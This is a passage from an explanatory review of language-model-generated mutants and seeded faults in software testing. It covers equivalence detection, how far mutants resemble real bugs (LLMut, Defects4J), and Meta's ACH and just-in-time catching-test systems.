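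| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compiled code | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| Standard machine learning on features of the code | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Neural network that reads the code's syntax tree | 70.0% | 44.6% |
| Code model left unchanged, with a classifier trained on its output | 81.9% | 75.2% |
| Code model trained further, together with the classifier | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| Text-generating model, instructions only | 60.5% | 30.1% |
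| Text-generating model, instructions and three examples | 56.1% | 59.5% |
| Text-generating model trained further on labelled pairs | 82.3% | 88.8% |

The low scores for comparing compiled code mostly reflect programs that wouldn't compile, which Shu and colleagues counted as wrong answers. When they labelled those pairs at random instead, the best scores rose to 57% on Java and 47% on C. When they treated the failures as "different", every "equivalent" verdict was correct, as expected, since two programs that compile to identical code can't behave differently. Comparing compiled code is a good first filter, but it misses equivalent mutants that compile to different code.

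In the C test set, 453 of the 544 pairs were equivalent, so a baseline detector that always answered "equivalent" would score 45.4%. Models that received only instructions scored lower.

An F1 score also doesn't show whether a model tends to miss equivalent mutants or wrongly flag genuine ones, but both counts can be calculated from the published precision and recall. On Java, GPT-4 with instructions alone found only 23 of the 249 equivalent mutants and wrongly flagged 24 of the 1,401 genuine ones. The best further-trained model, UniXCoder, found 160 and wrongly flagged 9. On C, the best model, CodeT5+, found 438 of the 453 equivalent mutants but wrongly flagged 11 of the 91 genuine ones (12%). If the same share of the genuine mutants that a test suite failed to catch were removed, the suite's score would rise. One likely reason for the wrong flags is that about five in six of the C training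 pairs were equivalent, so the model learned to expect that answer.

Training on both languages together raised the text-generating models' average score from 73.9% to 81.4% on Java and from 65.0% to 73.6% on C. For the code models with classifiers, the average barely changed on Java and fell by about two points on C.

One of the researchers also sorted 129 wrong answers by cause. In 37 cases the model mishandled the programming language's rules, especially for operators such as `--`, which change a variable while using it. In 33 it misjudged which values a comparison accepts, and in 32 it overlooked a condition that earlier lines had established. One C mutant from aircraft collision-avoidance code changed "at least the minimum separation" to "exactly the minimum separation". The model classified the two versions as equivalent, possibly because their text was similar.

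Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency in programs with large structural changes, which models tended to call different even when they were equivalent. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of 2,400 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the two hardest of the six categories, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%. Mutants usually involve small edits, so the main risk is that a model mistakes a serious change for a trivial one, which makes a test suite look better than it is.

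Neither study shows how well current models would do. Li and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and Shu and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and no models designed for step-by-step reasoning. The Java and C mutants came from fixed rules, so the results may not carry over to faults written by language models. The training and test pairs were random halves of mutants from the same 37 programs. A model trained on one half has seen much of the code in the other, so the trained models' scores are probably higher than they would be on new projects.

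### Checking the doubtful cases

Some researchers have a second model review the first one's work. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) used Claude Opus to write the mutants and GPT-5.4 to review them, giving the reviewer only the original program and the mutant. A person decided the cases where the reviewer's answers were inconsistent, which were at most 10% of the total. For each group of mutants, the researchers generated 30 to 50 candidates and kept 10 to 15. They left out the reviewer for a later set to save time and money, and say that lower-quality mutants may explain some of the difference in results.

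An evaluator who doesn't want to depend on a detector can report a range of scores instead. In the example with 100 mutants, the suite kills 72 and leaves 28 unresolved. Its score is 72% if all 28 are genuine faults and 100% if all are equivalent, and the range narrows each time someone classifies one of them. One person could classify all 28 in a little over two hours at the 4.6 minutes per mutant that Petrović's team needed.

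## Checking whether AI-written faults resemble real ones

"Realistic" can mean four different things when people apply it to a seeded fault.

1. The edit looks like one that a person made by mistake. Researchers check this by comparing the text or structure of the two edits.
2. The same tests fail. Researchers run one test suite on both faulty programs and compare the lists of failures.
3. A test that catches the seeded fault also catches the real one. Testers call such faults coupled.
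4. An assessor misses both equally often. Checking this means giving the assessor both kinds of fault and comparing its detection rates. Mills's formula depends on this sense.

A fault can be realistic in one sense but not in another. Suppose a programmer makes the blocked-user mistake in the post function by accident, so that a block applies only to friends. The function now has five tests: the original two, the two with an unblocked stranger, and one with a blocked stranger and a public post.

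| Version | First line | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug | `if is_blocked and is_friend: return False` | blocked stranger, public post |
| Mutant A | deleted | blocked stranger, public post; blocked friend, private post |
| Mutant B | `if is_blocked and not is_public: return False` | blocked stranger, public post |

Mutant A shares a failing test with the real bug, but the two aren't coupled. The original two-test suite kills A because one of its tests includes a blocked friend, but it misses the real bug. Mutant B fails exactly the same test as the real bug, so any suite drawn from these five tests that kills B also catches the bug. But B is a different fault because it lets a blocked friend read a public post, which the real bug doesn't. A sixth test that checked this would kill B and miss the real bug. Whether two faults count as similar or coupled depends on which tests exist.

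### The Ochiai score

The usual measure of the second sense is the Ochiai score, which compares the tests that fail on a mutant with the tests that fail on a real bug:

Ochiai score = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the bug × tests that fail on the mutant).

If a real bug fails four tests, a mutant fails three, and two tests fail on both, the score is 2 ÷ √(4 × 3), or 0.58. This is the geometric mean of one half, the fraction of the bug's failing tests that the mutant also fails, and two thirds, the fraction of the mutant's failing tests that the bug also fails. The score is 1 when exactly the same tests fail and 0 when the faults have no failing test in common. In the example above, mutant A scores 0.71 and mutant B scores 1, but B drops to 0.71 once someone adds the sixth test.

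Papers differ on how high a score has to be. Wang and colleagues count 0.8 as high, while *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) counts a mutant as mimicking a security flaw only if it scores exactly 1. The two thresholds often give the same result, because many bugs have only one test that exposes them. For such a bug, a mutant scores 1 if it fails only that test and at most 0.71 if it also fails others.

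### What rule-based mutants had already achieved

Language models have an advantage only if they do better than rules, and rules did reasonably well. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 rule-based mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except that one included a test that exposes the fault, so any extra mutants the larger suite detected were due to that test.

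Just and colleagues found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants from common rules. Another 10% would need new or stronger rules, and the remaining 17% were beyond the method. They also found that test suites that detect more mutants tend to catch more real faults. This held even after they controlled for how much code each suite runs, which matters because a suite that runs more code usually catches more mutants and more real faults.

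The 73% is a share of real faults, so we can infer little from it about a typical mutant. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants, made with 31 rules, against 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled. Tip and colleagues cite a study of μBERT on 45 security flaws in which only 1.17% of the mutants that tests could kill were strongly coupled.

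Rules also do badly at reproducing faults they weren't designed for. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that a tool with rules for machine-learning programs could reproduce only 20% of the faults in several public collections. The figure was 43% without two collections that the tool wasn't built to handle. A language model has no fixed list of edits, so in principle it could write faults that the rules miss.

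### Language models and rules compared on 851 bugs

The largest comparison is Wang and colleagues' study introducing LLMut. It used 605 real bugs from Defects4J and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of faulty programs that people submitted to the contest site AtCoder. The researchers used 15 combinations of tool and model to generate over 700,000 mutants from the corrected versions of these programs. PIT and Major apply fixed rules, LEAM and μBERT use small trained models, and BugFarm, LLMorpheus and LLMut use large language models.

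In this study, a tool that writes mutants "detects" a real bug if at least one of its mutants fails a test that also fails on the bug. This is different from an assessor's detection rate. The study's "coupling rate" is the share of non-duplicate mutants that fail at least one test that exposes the bug. This definition of coupling is looser than the one above, and mutant A would meet it.

| Tool and model | Bugs detected | Bugs with a high Ochiai score | Coupling rate | Mutants that compile | Duplicates |
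|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Major | 66.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% | 97% | 0% |
| LEAM | 63.9% | 32.4% | 38.1% | 44.5% | 2.3% |
| μBERT | 60.5% | 29.3% | 47.3% | 26.5% | 1.7% |
| BugFarm, DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% | 17.9% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 4.5% |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 68.1% | 6.9% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 89.9% | 56.2% | 50.6% | 76.4% | 7.8% |
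| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 59.8% | 50.8% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| LLMut, StarChat | 38.5% | 26.0% | 34.0% | 16.4% | 12.8% |

The best result, 91.1%, is well above Major's 66.9%. But the result depends on the prompt and the model. With the same DeepSeek model, LLMorpheus barely beats Major and BugFarm does worse. StarChat, a small model from 2023, does worse than PIT even with the best prompt.

The abstract gives detection rates of 76.47% for language models and 44.15% for rule-based tools, with a stated gain of 32.99 points, but the difference is 32.32. The 76.47% is probably the error, because weighting each combination's detection rate by its number of mutants gives the language models an average of 77.14%, which is 32.99 points above 44.15%. The body of the paper also gives a different average for the rule-based tools, 41.64%.

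The weighting distorts the comparison more than the slip does. PIT made 94% of the rule-based mutants, so the rule-based average is almost entirely PIT's result. The best model and prompt show a gain of 24 points over Major.

Having more mutants doesn't explain that gain. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11,397 randomly chosen mutants from each tool, and LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 still detected 89.2% of the bugs while Major detected 68.8%. (Major can't really have detected more bugs with fewer mutants, so at least one of its two figures must be slightly wrong.)

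### How much a detected bug proves

The researchers kept only mutants within three lines of the known bug, which helped every tool in the comparison with placement. A test that exposes the bug will usually run those lines, so almost any serious breakage there makes the test fail, and even a mutant that crashes the function would count as detecting the bug.

In their later study of SMART, Wang and colleagues removed this help and had the models mutate whole methods. GPT-4o with the LLMut prompt detected only 29.9% of 701 Defects4J bugs, compared with 92% of 605 in the first study. It returned only 14% of the mutants the prompt requested. When the researchers split the methods into chunks and supplied similar past fixes, GPT-4o returned 49% of the requested mutants and detected 89.4% of the bugs. As with the other models, the gain seems to come from having more mutants in more places. The later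 study included no rule-based tool, so it doesn't show whether Major's detection rate would have fallen as much.

The first study also sorted mutants by which tests failed, and its categories allow a stricter comparison. The table below groups them.

| Tool and model | Fails only tests that expose the bug | Fails those and others | Fails only other tests | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 11.9% | 11.6% | 30.6% | 45.9% |
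| Major | 10.7% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 47.9% |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 13.6% | 38.4% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 8.0% | 42.7% | 23.1% | 26.3% |
| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 13.1% | 37.7% | 24.1% | 25.1% |

The first column of figures shows strict coupling, meaning that any test in the suite that kills one of these mutants also catches the real bug. The language models have almost no advantage on this measure, with shares from 8% to 14%, compared with 11% and 12% for the rule-based tools. Nearly all of their lead over Major in coupling rate comes from mutants like A, which also fail tests that the code with the real bug passes.

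These categories can also be used to compare how hard the faults are to catch. A suite made up only of the tests that pass on the real bug is roughly what the developers had before they found it. By definition, such suites catch none of the real bugs, but they kill 62% of the mutants that DeepSeek-V3 wrote with LLMut, 66% of GPT-4o's and 41% of Major's. So the language models' faults were easier for these suites to catch than Major's, and both were much easier than the real bugs.

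That comparison puts all the tools at a disadvantage because the collection excludes bugs that the existing tests caught immediately. It describes the bugs that get past testing, and an estimate of their number based on any of these mutants would be too low.

The study's summary table has a column for the average Ochiai score, but in 14 of the 15 rows the figure is the number of high-scoring bugs divided by 851, so the table above labels it that way. The paper defines a bug's score as the average over all its mutants. The SMART study uses the same definition and reports that 300 of 701 bugs scored at least 0.8, yet it gives an overall average of 0.29. Those 300 bugs would bring the average to at least 0.34 even if the others all scored zero, so the count probably uses the best mutant for each bug. A model may therefore write one very similar mutant for a bug among many that are nothing like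 it, which would suit someone looking for new tests but not someone estimating a detection rate.

### Larger and more varied edits

Language models make bigger changes to code than rules do. Wang and colleagues compared original and altered programs using their syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts such as calls and conditions. A single change to the tree produced 69% of the mutants from Major, a rule-based tool, and 46% of those from DeepSeek-V3 with LLMut. Major's mutants introduced two new kinds of part, compared with 49 for DeepSeek-V3's. Some of the language models' edits depended on the meaning of names. In a charting library, a GPT model inferred from a variable called `rightBlock` that there would be a `leftBlock`, and swapped them.

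The test that exposes the real bug at that spot didn't kill this mutant. The mutant looks like a mistake a programmer might make, and it could still lead someone to write a useful test, but by the study's own measures it doesn't resemble the real bug. The study shows that language models write more varied faults, but it didn't measure the size and variety of the real bugs' edits, so it doesn't show that the variety matches people's. The most common new part in the models' mutants was a fixed value, as when a model replaces a comparison with `true`, and rules can make that change too.

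### The price in unusable mutants

Averaged over all the language-model combinations, 67% of the mutants compiled, 9% were duplicates and about 5% were equivalent to the original program, compared with 99.9%, 0% and 1% for the rule-based tools. The better models beat the language-model average. About 66 of every 100 mutants that DeepSeek-V3 wrote with LLMut compiled, were distinct and changed the program's behaviour, compared with about 95 of every 100 from Major.

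In a sample of 384 compilation failures from the GPT models, the most common cause was a call to a method that doesn't exist (27%), followed by broken code structure such as unmatched brackets (23%). These failures waste little more than computing time, because the compiler catches them all.

Equivalent mutants take more work to identify. Two of the researchers spent about 13 hours each labelling samples of roughly 96 mutants per combination. They found six equivalent mutants from DeepSeek-V3 and two from Major, but numbers that small could easily differ by chance. The difference is clearer among surviving mutants, which an engineer has to read. In a second set of samples, 12 of 95 survivors from DeepSeek-V3 were equivalent, compared with 4 of 96 from Major.

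The most recent model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V3, dates from December 2024, and current models probably write code that compiles more often. The SMART study comes closest to a replication, but it comes from the same group and also used no model released after 2024. Kiele and colleagues used newer models but didn't compare the faults those models wrote with real bugs.

### Recall of public bugs

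Defects4J has been public since 2014, so a model may have seen the bugs and their fixes in training. If it reproduces a bug from memory, the mutant will match the real bug, but the match won't show how well the model would do on a company's private code.

ConDefects gives a partial check, because the 246 bugs date from March to June 2024, after the end of GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o with LLMut detected 85% of them and Major detected 56%. On Defects4J the figures were 92% and 71%. The model's lead was larger on the bugs it couldn't have seen, which is good evidence that recall doesn't explain its higher detection rate. (DeepSeek-V3 came out after the contest bugs, so they can't serve as a check on it.)

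The Ochiai scores are less reassuring. GPT-4o had about twice as many high-scoring bugs as Major on Defects4J (49% against 25%), but its lead was smaller on ConDefects (73% against 61%). This pattern could arise because GPT-4o recalled Defects4J bugs from its training data, or because the ConDefects contest programs are short and may contain simpler mistakes that Major's rules can imitate. The ConDefects counts also contain an error, since they list 150 high-scoring bugs for Major but only 138 detected ones, and only a detected bug can have a high score. If Major detected 150, GPT-4o would still lead it by 24 points on detection.

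Wang and colleagues also looked for mutants whose text exactly matched the real bug. On Defects4J, GPT-4o produced 63 and Major produced 22. On ConDefects, GPT-4o produced 25 and Major produced 92. Some of GPT-4o's 63 matches on Defects4J may well be memorized. Even without the bugs it matched exactly, GPT-4o would still have detected at least 494 on Defects4J, against Major's 431. GPT-4o mini produced 138 exact matches, and losing all of those bugs would leave it level with Major. This check misses bugs that a model has partly memorized and reproduces in slightly different text.

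### Difficulty for a reader

Two faults can cause the same tests to fail even though one is much easier for a reader to spot. DebugBench, the collection of GPT-4 bugs, contains comments that announce the bugs, and Szalontai and colleagues found that some of its programs even had the word "bug" in a variable's value. Adding a comment such as "Here is the bug" doesn't change any test results, so the Ochiai score stays the same, but it makes the fault trivial to find by reading.

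Szalontai and colleagues offer different evidence that their faults are realistic. Open models repaired fewer of these faults than of the bugs in older benchmarks, and small models became better at fixing bugs after training on them. But faults can be hard to repair and useful for training without being typical of real ones or as hard to find.

A low Ochiai score can rule out some unrealistic seeded faults. If a real bug makes one test fail and the seeded one makes two hundred fail, the two are unlikely to be equally hard to notice. A high score doesn't establish that they are equally hard to notice, and finding out requires giving reviewers both kinds of fault.

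### Deliberate and accidental faults

A model writing a seeded fault starts from correct code and breaks a chosen part of it. A programmer who makes a real mistake is usually unaware of it, and the misunderstanding can spread to the comments, names and tests. If a model changes only the check for blocked users in the post function, it may leave behind a comment that blocked users can't read anything, which gives a reviewer a clue. A programmer who misunderstood the rule would probably have written a comment that matches the faulty code.

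Microsoft's *BugPilot* (2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs, both made by a language model. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for editing real software projects. In one condition, they told it to introduce bugs and check that they broke existing behaviour. In the other, they asked it to add a feature, and kept the result as a bug if the feature broke an existing test. The accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models tested. The deliberate bugs were the next hardest, followed by bugs from two earlier collections.

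This supports the worry that faults written on request are too easy to find, though the comparison has limits. Adding a feature usually takes more code than planting a bug, so the accidental bugs may have been harder to find because the changes were larger. Existing tests also caught every accidental bug in this set, whereas the bugs that matter most in practice are the ones that pass every test.

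Another way to get a fault without asking for one is to change the description of what the program should do, as *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) does. The new code follows a slightly wrong description, much like the code of a programmer who misread a requirement. Such a fault could be several edits away from the correct program, contrary to the competent programmer hypothesis, which assumes that programmers' mistakes are small.

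### Whose faults the seeded ones should resemble

Even a collection of real faults represents only some of the faults that people make. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept 357 faults, after dropping those that wouldn't compile, that no test could reproduce, or that they couldn't separate from other changes. The 1,179 couldn't include faults that nobody had noticed. The Defects4J bugs in Wang and colleagues' comparison date from 2006 to 2019 and come from a dozen open-source Java projects. A model that imitated them perfectly might still write faults unlike those in, for example, a new payments system.

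A company can make injected faults more like its real ones by basing them on its own bug reports. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that reads bug reports and injects faults of the kind they describe. When the tool injected 100 faults for each real one, the best of them had an Ochiai score above 0.5 for more than half of the real faults. Rule-based mutants scored much lower. Many of the tool's injected faults were still little like the real faults they targeted.

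Past bugs become a worse guide as models write more of the code. An AI reviewer that checks another model's work needs to catch that model's accidental mistakes, but none of these comparisons tested whether seeded faults resemble such mistakes. Faults that a language model writes on request might resemble models' accidental mistakes more closely than people's, because the same habits could shape both. The resemblance might also be weaker, if a model rarely makes by accident the faults it can plant on request. To find out, researchers would need to collect faults that models introduced during ordinary work and that the existing tests missed. *BugPilot*'s method of asking for features could produce such faults, but someone would have to find them without the help of a failing test.

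## Turning faults into tests, at Meta and elsewhere

A surviving mutant reveals behaviour that no test checks, and somebody then has to write the missing test. In Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), a language model writes a fault that the existing tests miss, then a test that catches it, and an engineer decides whether to keep the test. Faults used this way don't have to be typical of real ones.

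### From a privacy concern to a new test

ACH starts from a concern described in plain text, which can be vague. An engineer might take the concern from a past bug, a new regulation or a manager's worry. Foster and colleagues describe a deployment that ran from late October to the end of December 2024. The concern there was privacy, and past privacy bugs served as patterns for the new faults. Llama 3.1 70B did all the writing, without extra training for the task.

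ACH works through one class at a time:

1. It gives the model some background on the concern, the class, the class's existing tests and the code change behind a past bug. The prompt asks for a new version of the class in which every method contains a typical bug that violates privacy in a similar way, with comments marking the altered code.
2. It compiles the new version and runs the existing tests on it. If the version doesn't compile or a test fails, ACH discards it and tries again.
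3. It drops any version that matches the original and asks the model whether the rest are equivalent to it. (On its own, this last check missed about half of the equivalent mutants.)
4. It gives the model the original class, the mutant and the existing tests, and asks for extra tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. It runs the new tests and keeps those that do both.
6. It submits each new test for code review, as an engineer would, with a summary that shows the mutant as an example of what the test catches.

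With the blocked-user fault, for instance, step 4 would have to produce a test with a blocked stranger and a public post.

ACH's prompt gives the fault-writer the existing tests but, unlike Kiele and colleagues' prompt, doesn't ask it to get past them. ACH instead generates versions until one happens to pass. Because the prompt asks for a bug in every method, one mutant can contain several faults, and a test that exposes any of them kills the mutant.

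### What running the tests guarantees

Because ACH runs the code, it can guarantee that every test it submits builds, passes consistently on the current code, and fails on a fault that no existing test caught. An engineer who distrusts the model can confirm all three by rerunning the test.

Foster and colleagues also want the tests to be relevant to the concern and to match the style of the team's other tests, but ACH can't guarantee either. A model asked about privacy may write a fault, and then a test, about a missing value unrelated to privacy, and running the test won't reveal the mismatch. The engineers have to judge relevance and style when they review the test.

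The guarantees also assume that the current code, which serves as the oracle, is correct. The prompt in step 4 tells the model that the original class is correct, but nothing in ACH checks this. If the class already contains a bug, a test that passes on it may require the buggy behaviour.

### From 10,795 classes to 571 tests

Foster and colleagues ran ACH on code from seven Meta platforms, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and on code that several of them share.

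| Stage | Number | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 | |
| Mutants written | 31,677 | about 3 per class |
| Built and passed every existing test | 9,095 | 29% |
| Believed not to be equivalent | 4,660 | 51% |
| New tests that kill a mutant | 571 | 12% |

ACH stops writing mutants for a class once one of them builds and passes the tests, so the 9,095 mutants that did so each come from a different class, and those classes make up 84% of the total. Only about 5% of classes ended up with a new test, but most of the waste is computing time, because engineers see only the output counted in the last row.

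Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) ran only lines of code that the existing tests already ran, but each one catches a fault that every existing test misses. A tool that kept only tests that add line coverage would have discarded them. They may run the same lines with different inputs, or check a result that no other test checks.

Foster and colleagues compared ACH with TestGen-LLM, an earlier Meta tool that writes tests to cover more lines. TestGen-LLM produced tests for 32% of the classes, but those tests killed only 2.4% of the genuine mutants, compared with 15% for ACH. The comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests to kill those mutants. It shows that tests written to add coverage rarely kill these mutants by chance, but not which tool's tests would catch more real faults.

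### What the engineers judged

In a first trial, Foster and colleagues submitted 30 tests for ordinary code review. Engineers reviewed 29 and accepted 27, four of them after simple changes. In December 2024, twelve engineers reviewed another 191 tests at events for the WhatsApp and Messenger teams, and accepted 140 of them (73%). They also scored 175 tests for relevance to privacy. They rated 15 definitely relevant and 48 possibly relevant (together 36%), and 64 definitely irrelevant (37%).

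The engineers therefore accepted many tests that had little to do with privacy. Before the first Messenger round, the researchers had removed ten tests that dealt only with crashes on missing values, because they expected engineers to reject them. The researchers stopped removing such tests once they saw that engineers accepted irrelevant ones. According to their comments, the engineers mostly accepted tests that covered non-trivial code or checked a tricky special case, and tended to reject tests of one-line functions and tests written in an unsuitable style.

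Acceptance also varied by team. Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests and WhatsApp engineers accepted 50 of 91, although the WhatsApp engineers rated slightly more of theirs as relevant. Foster and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have different cultures.

None of this is evidence that the faults were realistic, because the engineers judged the tests rather than the mutants. A test of an unusual input is useful even if the fault behind it was an implausible privacy bug. A test's relevance shows only that it concerns privacy, not that the fault was realistic. Meta could check realism by comparing the faults with privacy bugs that engineers made later, or by counting how many later bugs the new tests stopped, but Foster and colleagues report neither.

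They do suggest a use that would require the seeded faults to be realistic. If ACH can easily write privacy faults that the tests miss in one part of the code but struggles to in another, they propose treating the difference as a sign of where the privacy risk lies. But the number of missed faults also depends on how good the tests are and which bugs the model can easily write. Without evidence that seeded faults occur where real ones do, engineers using this measure could focus on the wrong part of the code.

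### Catching a fault before it enters the code

ACH writes hardening tests, which pass on the current code and are meant to catch faults introduced by later changes. These tests seldom fail. Meta wrote 754 of them for code that programmers were about to change, and six failed when run on the changed code.

A catching test is meant to fail on a proposed change because the change is faulty. Programmers can't add it to the codebase along with that change, because it would fail. Either the programmer fixes the change, or the new behaviour turns out to be intended and the test is discarded. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such tests and has been in production since September 2025. It runs overnight on changes that a separate tool has rated as likely to cause serious failures.

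Suppose a programmer adds a 10% student discount to a shop's pricing code. The model works out what the programmer was trying to do from the change's code, title and summary. It then lists ways the change could go wrong, such as giving everyone the discount. For each risk, it writes a mutant of the old code, here one that always takes 10% off. Next it writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant, such as one checking that an ordinary customer pays the full £50. The system then runs the test on the programmer's actual change. If the test fails there, an ordinary customer now pays a different price, and someone should check whether the programmer intended that.

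A test written to catch an imagined mistake can also catch a different, real one. For example, the programmer's code may treat anyone without a student record as a student, a mistake the model never generated. The same test still fails if its ordinary customer has no student record. Becker and colleagues rely here on the coupling effect between simple and complicated faults.

A failing test can also be a false alarm. Suppose the model writes a test that checks that a student pays £50. The test passes on the old code and fails on the new code because the programmer deliberately changed the price. The old code can't serve as the oracle, since changes are often meant to alter what the code does. The oracle has to be a person who knows what the programmer intended.

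Meta also runs a simpler version that leaves out the risks. It treats the proposed change itself as a mutant and tries to generate tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Becker and colleagues compared both versions with Meta's existing tools. In the table, a candidate is a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new.

| Source of the tests | Tests | Candidates | Share of tests | Share of changes with a candidate |
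|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed by coincidence while ACH was writing hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not given |
| TestGen-LLM, any test that passes on the old code | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, only tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | not given |
| ACH hardening tests | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Inferred risks written as mutants | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

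The study's headline total of 22,126 tests includes every method in the table, but the two catching methods generated only 2,432 of them. Together, they produced candidates about four times as often as the hardening tools and about 20 times as often as coincidence did. The fourfold figure excludes the TestGen-LLM tests that didn't have to add coverage, which found candidates on 3.6% of changes, close to the simpler catching method's 4.0%. Writing the risks as mutants roughly doubled the simpler method's share.

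But a candidate is only a change in behaviour, and the programmer may have intended it, so a method that finds twice as many candidates does not necessarily find twice as many bugs.

### Separating bugs from intended changes

Almost all the candidates are false alarms, so Meta built automated filters to discard the least promising ones before a person looks at them. One filter uses fixed rules to score tests. For example, it lowers a test's score if the test requires a function to be called an exact number of times, because that depends on how the code works inside rather than on what it does. It raises the score if a programmer described the change as a tidy-up but the code's behaviour changed.

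The other filters use language models. Each model receives the test, the record of its failure, the code change and the inferred intention, and judges whether the new behaviour looks unexpected. One score measures how confidently Llama 3.3 answers yes or no. Another is the median rating from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

Engineers examined 600 candidates by hand, and Becker and colleagues report that discarding those with the lowest model scores would have saved about 70% of that work. Over 98% of the discarded candidates were false alarms. The researchers point out that this figure is unimpressive when nearly every candidate is a false alarm, since a filter that rejected everything would also score highly. The important measure is how many real bugs the filters threw away. The researchers believe there were none, but they give no count.

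They also checked the filters against the outcome of code review. If the filters work, they should rate changes that programmers later abandoned or reviewers sent back as more suspect than changes that reviewers accepted. Five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction for the simpler catching method, but only one of six did for the method based on inferred risks. The test is rough because programmers abandon changes for many reasons and accepted changes can contain bugs. Still, it gives little evidence that the filters work for the inferred-risk method, which produces the most candidates.

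### Eight confirmed bugs

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, Meta's team contacted engineers about 41 candidates. They described the change in behaviour rather than sending the test. For example, they would say that an expression used to be true and is now false, and ask whether the engineer expected that. Engineers could dismiss an intended change within a few minutes.

In eight of the 41 cases (19.5%), the engineer confirmed a bug. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production, according to a detailed analysis that Meta carried out on each. Two of the others led engineers to add protective code, and the authors of the remaining two changes abandoned them. (One sentence in the study gives seven confirmed bugs, but the 19.5% matches eight.)

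This is much stronger evidence than the acceptance figures from 2024, because the engineers had made these mistakes unintentionally and the system found them before they reached users. But the 19.5% applies only to candidates that people had judged worth reporting, so it would probably be lower if the system reported every candidate. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 41 cases; a standard 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34%.

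The eight bugs also provide little evidence about whether the seeded faults were realistic. Becker and colleagues don't report how many of the bugs came from inferred risks and how many from the simpler method, which uses no seeded faults, or compare the mutants with the bugs. The results also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faulty changes went through without an alarm.

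Most tests that the catching system writes pass on the proposed change and so raise no alarm. Over a month from November to December 2025, 7,987 of 8,797 did. Becker and colleagues suggest keeping such tests as hardening tests, so that the computing time isn't wasted when a change turns out to be fine.

### Rule-based faults with an AI test-writer

Meta uses language models to write both the faults and the tests. A cheaper arrangement is to generate the faults with fixed rules and have a model write only the tests. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, does this. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MutGen, a research tool that does the same, and evaluates it on 204 Java methods from HumanEval and from solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles.

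MutGen runs PIT, a rule-based tool, to find mutants that survive or sit on lines that no test reaches. It gives Llama 3.3 70B this list, the code and a short summary of what the code does, and prompts it to write tests that kill the remaining mutants. One HumanEval method checks whether a date is valid. PIT changed "day less than 1" to "day less than or equal to 1", so the mutant rejects the first of April. Without the list, the model tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, which the original and the mutant treat alike. Only a test on the first of the month kills this mutant. For another HumanEval method, the model wrote tests that ran every line and every branch but killed only 4% of the mutants.

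| Method | Mutation score, HumanEval | Mutation score, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite, a search-based tool without a language model | 69.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 without the list of mutants | 77.9% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The table overstates MutGen's advantage, because its model was given a list of mutants and wrote tests for them, and PIT then graded those tests with the same kind of mutants. The other two methods had no such list. The mutation score shows that a model can follow directions to a particular gap, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how many real faults the tests would find. Wang, Xu and colleagues didn't try the tests on any real faults. Removing the summary of the code lowered the score more than removing the list of mutants did.

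When a new test fails on the original program, MutGen prompts the model to repair the test. If the test expected 5 and the program returned 6, the model is told to change the 5 to a 6. If the test expected a condition to be true and it was false, the model is told to make the test expect false. This makes sense if the program is right, which Wang, Xu and colleagues assume. But if the program is wrong, the original test had found a bug and the repair hides it.

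### A fault-writer and a test-writer that respond to each other

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which two AI agents take turns. One writes tests, and the other writes one-line mutants, using the example bugs from LLMut. The mutant-writer adds more mutants on lines that no test reaches and on lines where earlier mutants survived. The test-writer then gets a description of each surviving mutant and tries to kill it. The test-writer always goes last, so it has a chance to respond to every batch of mutants.

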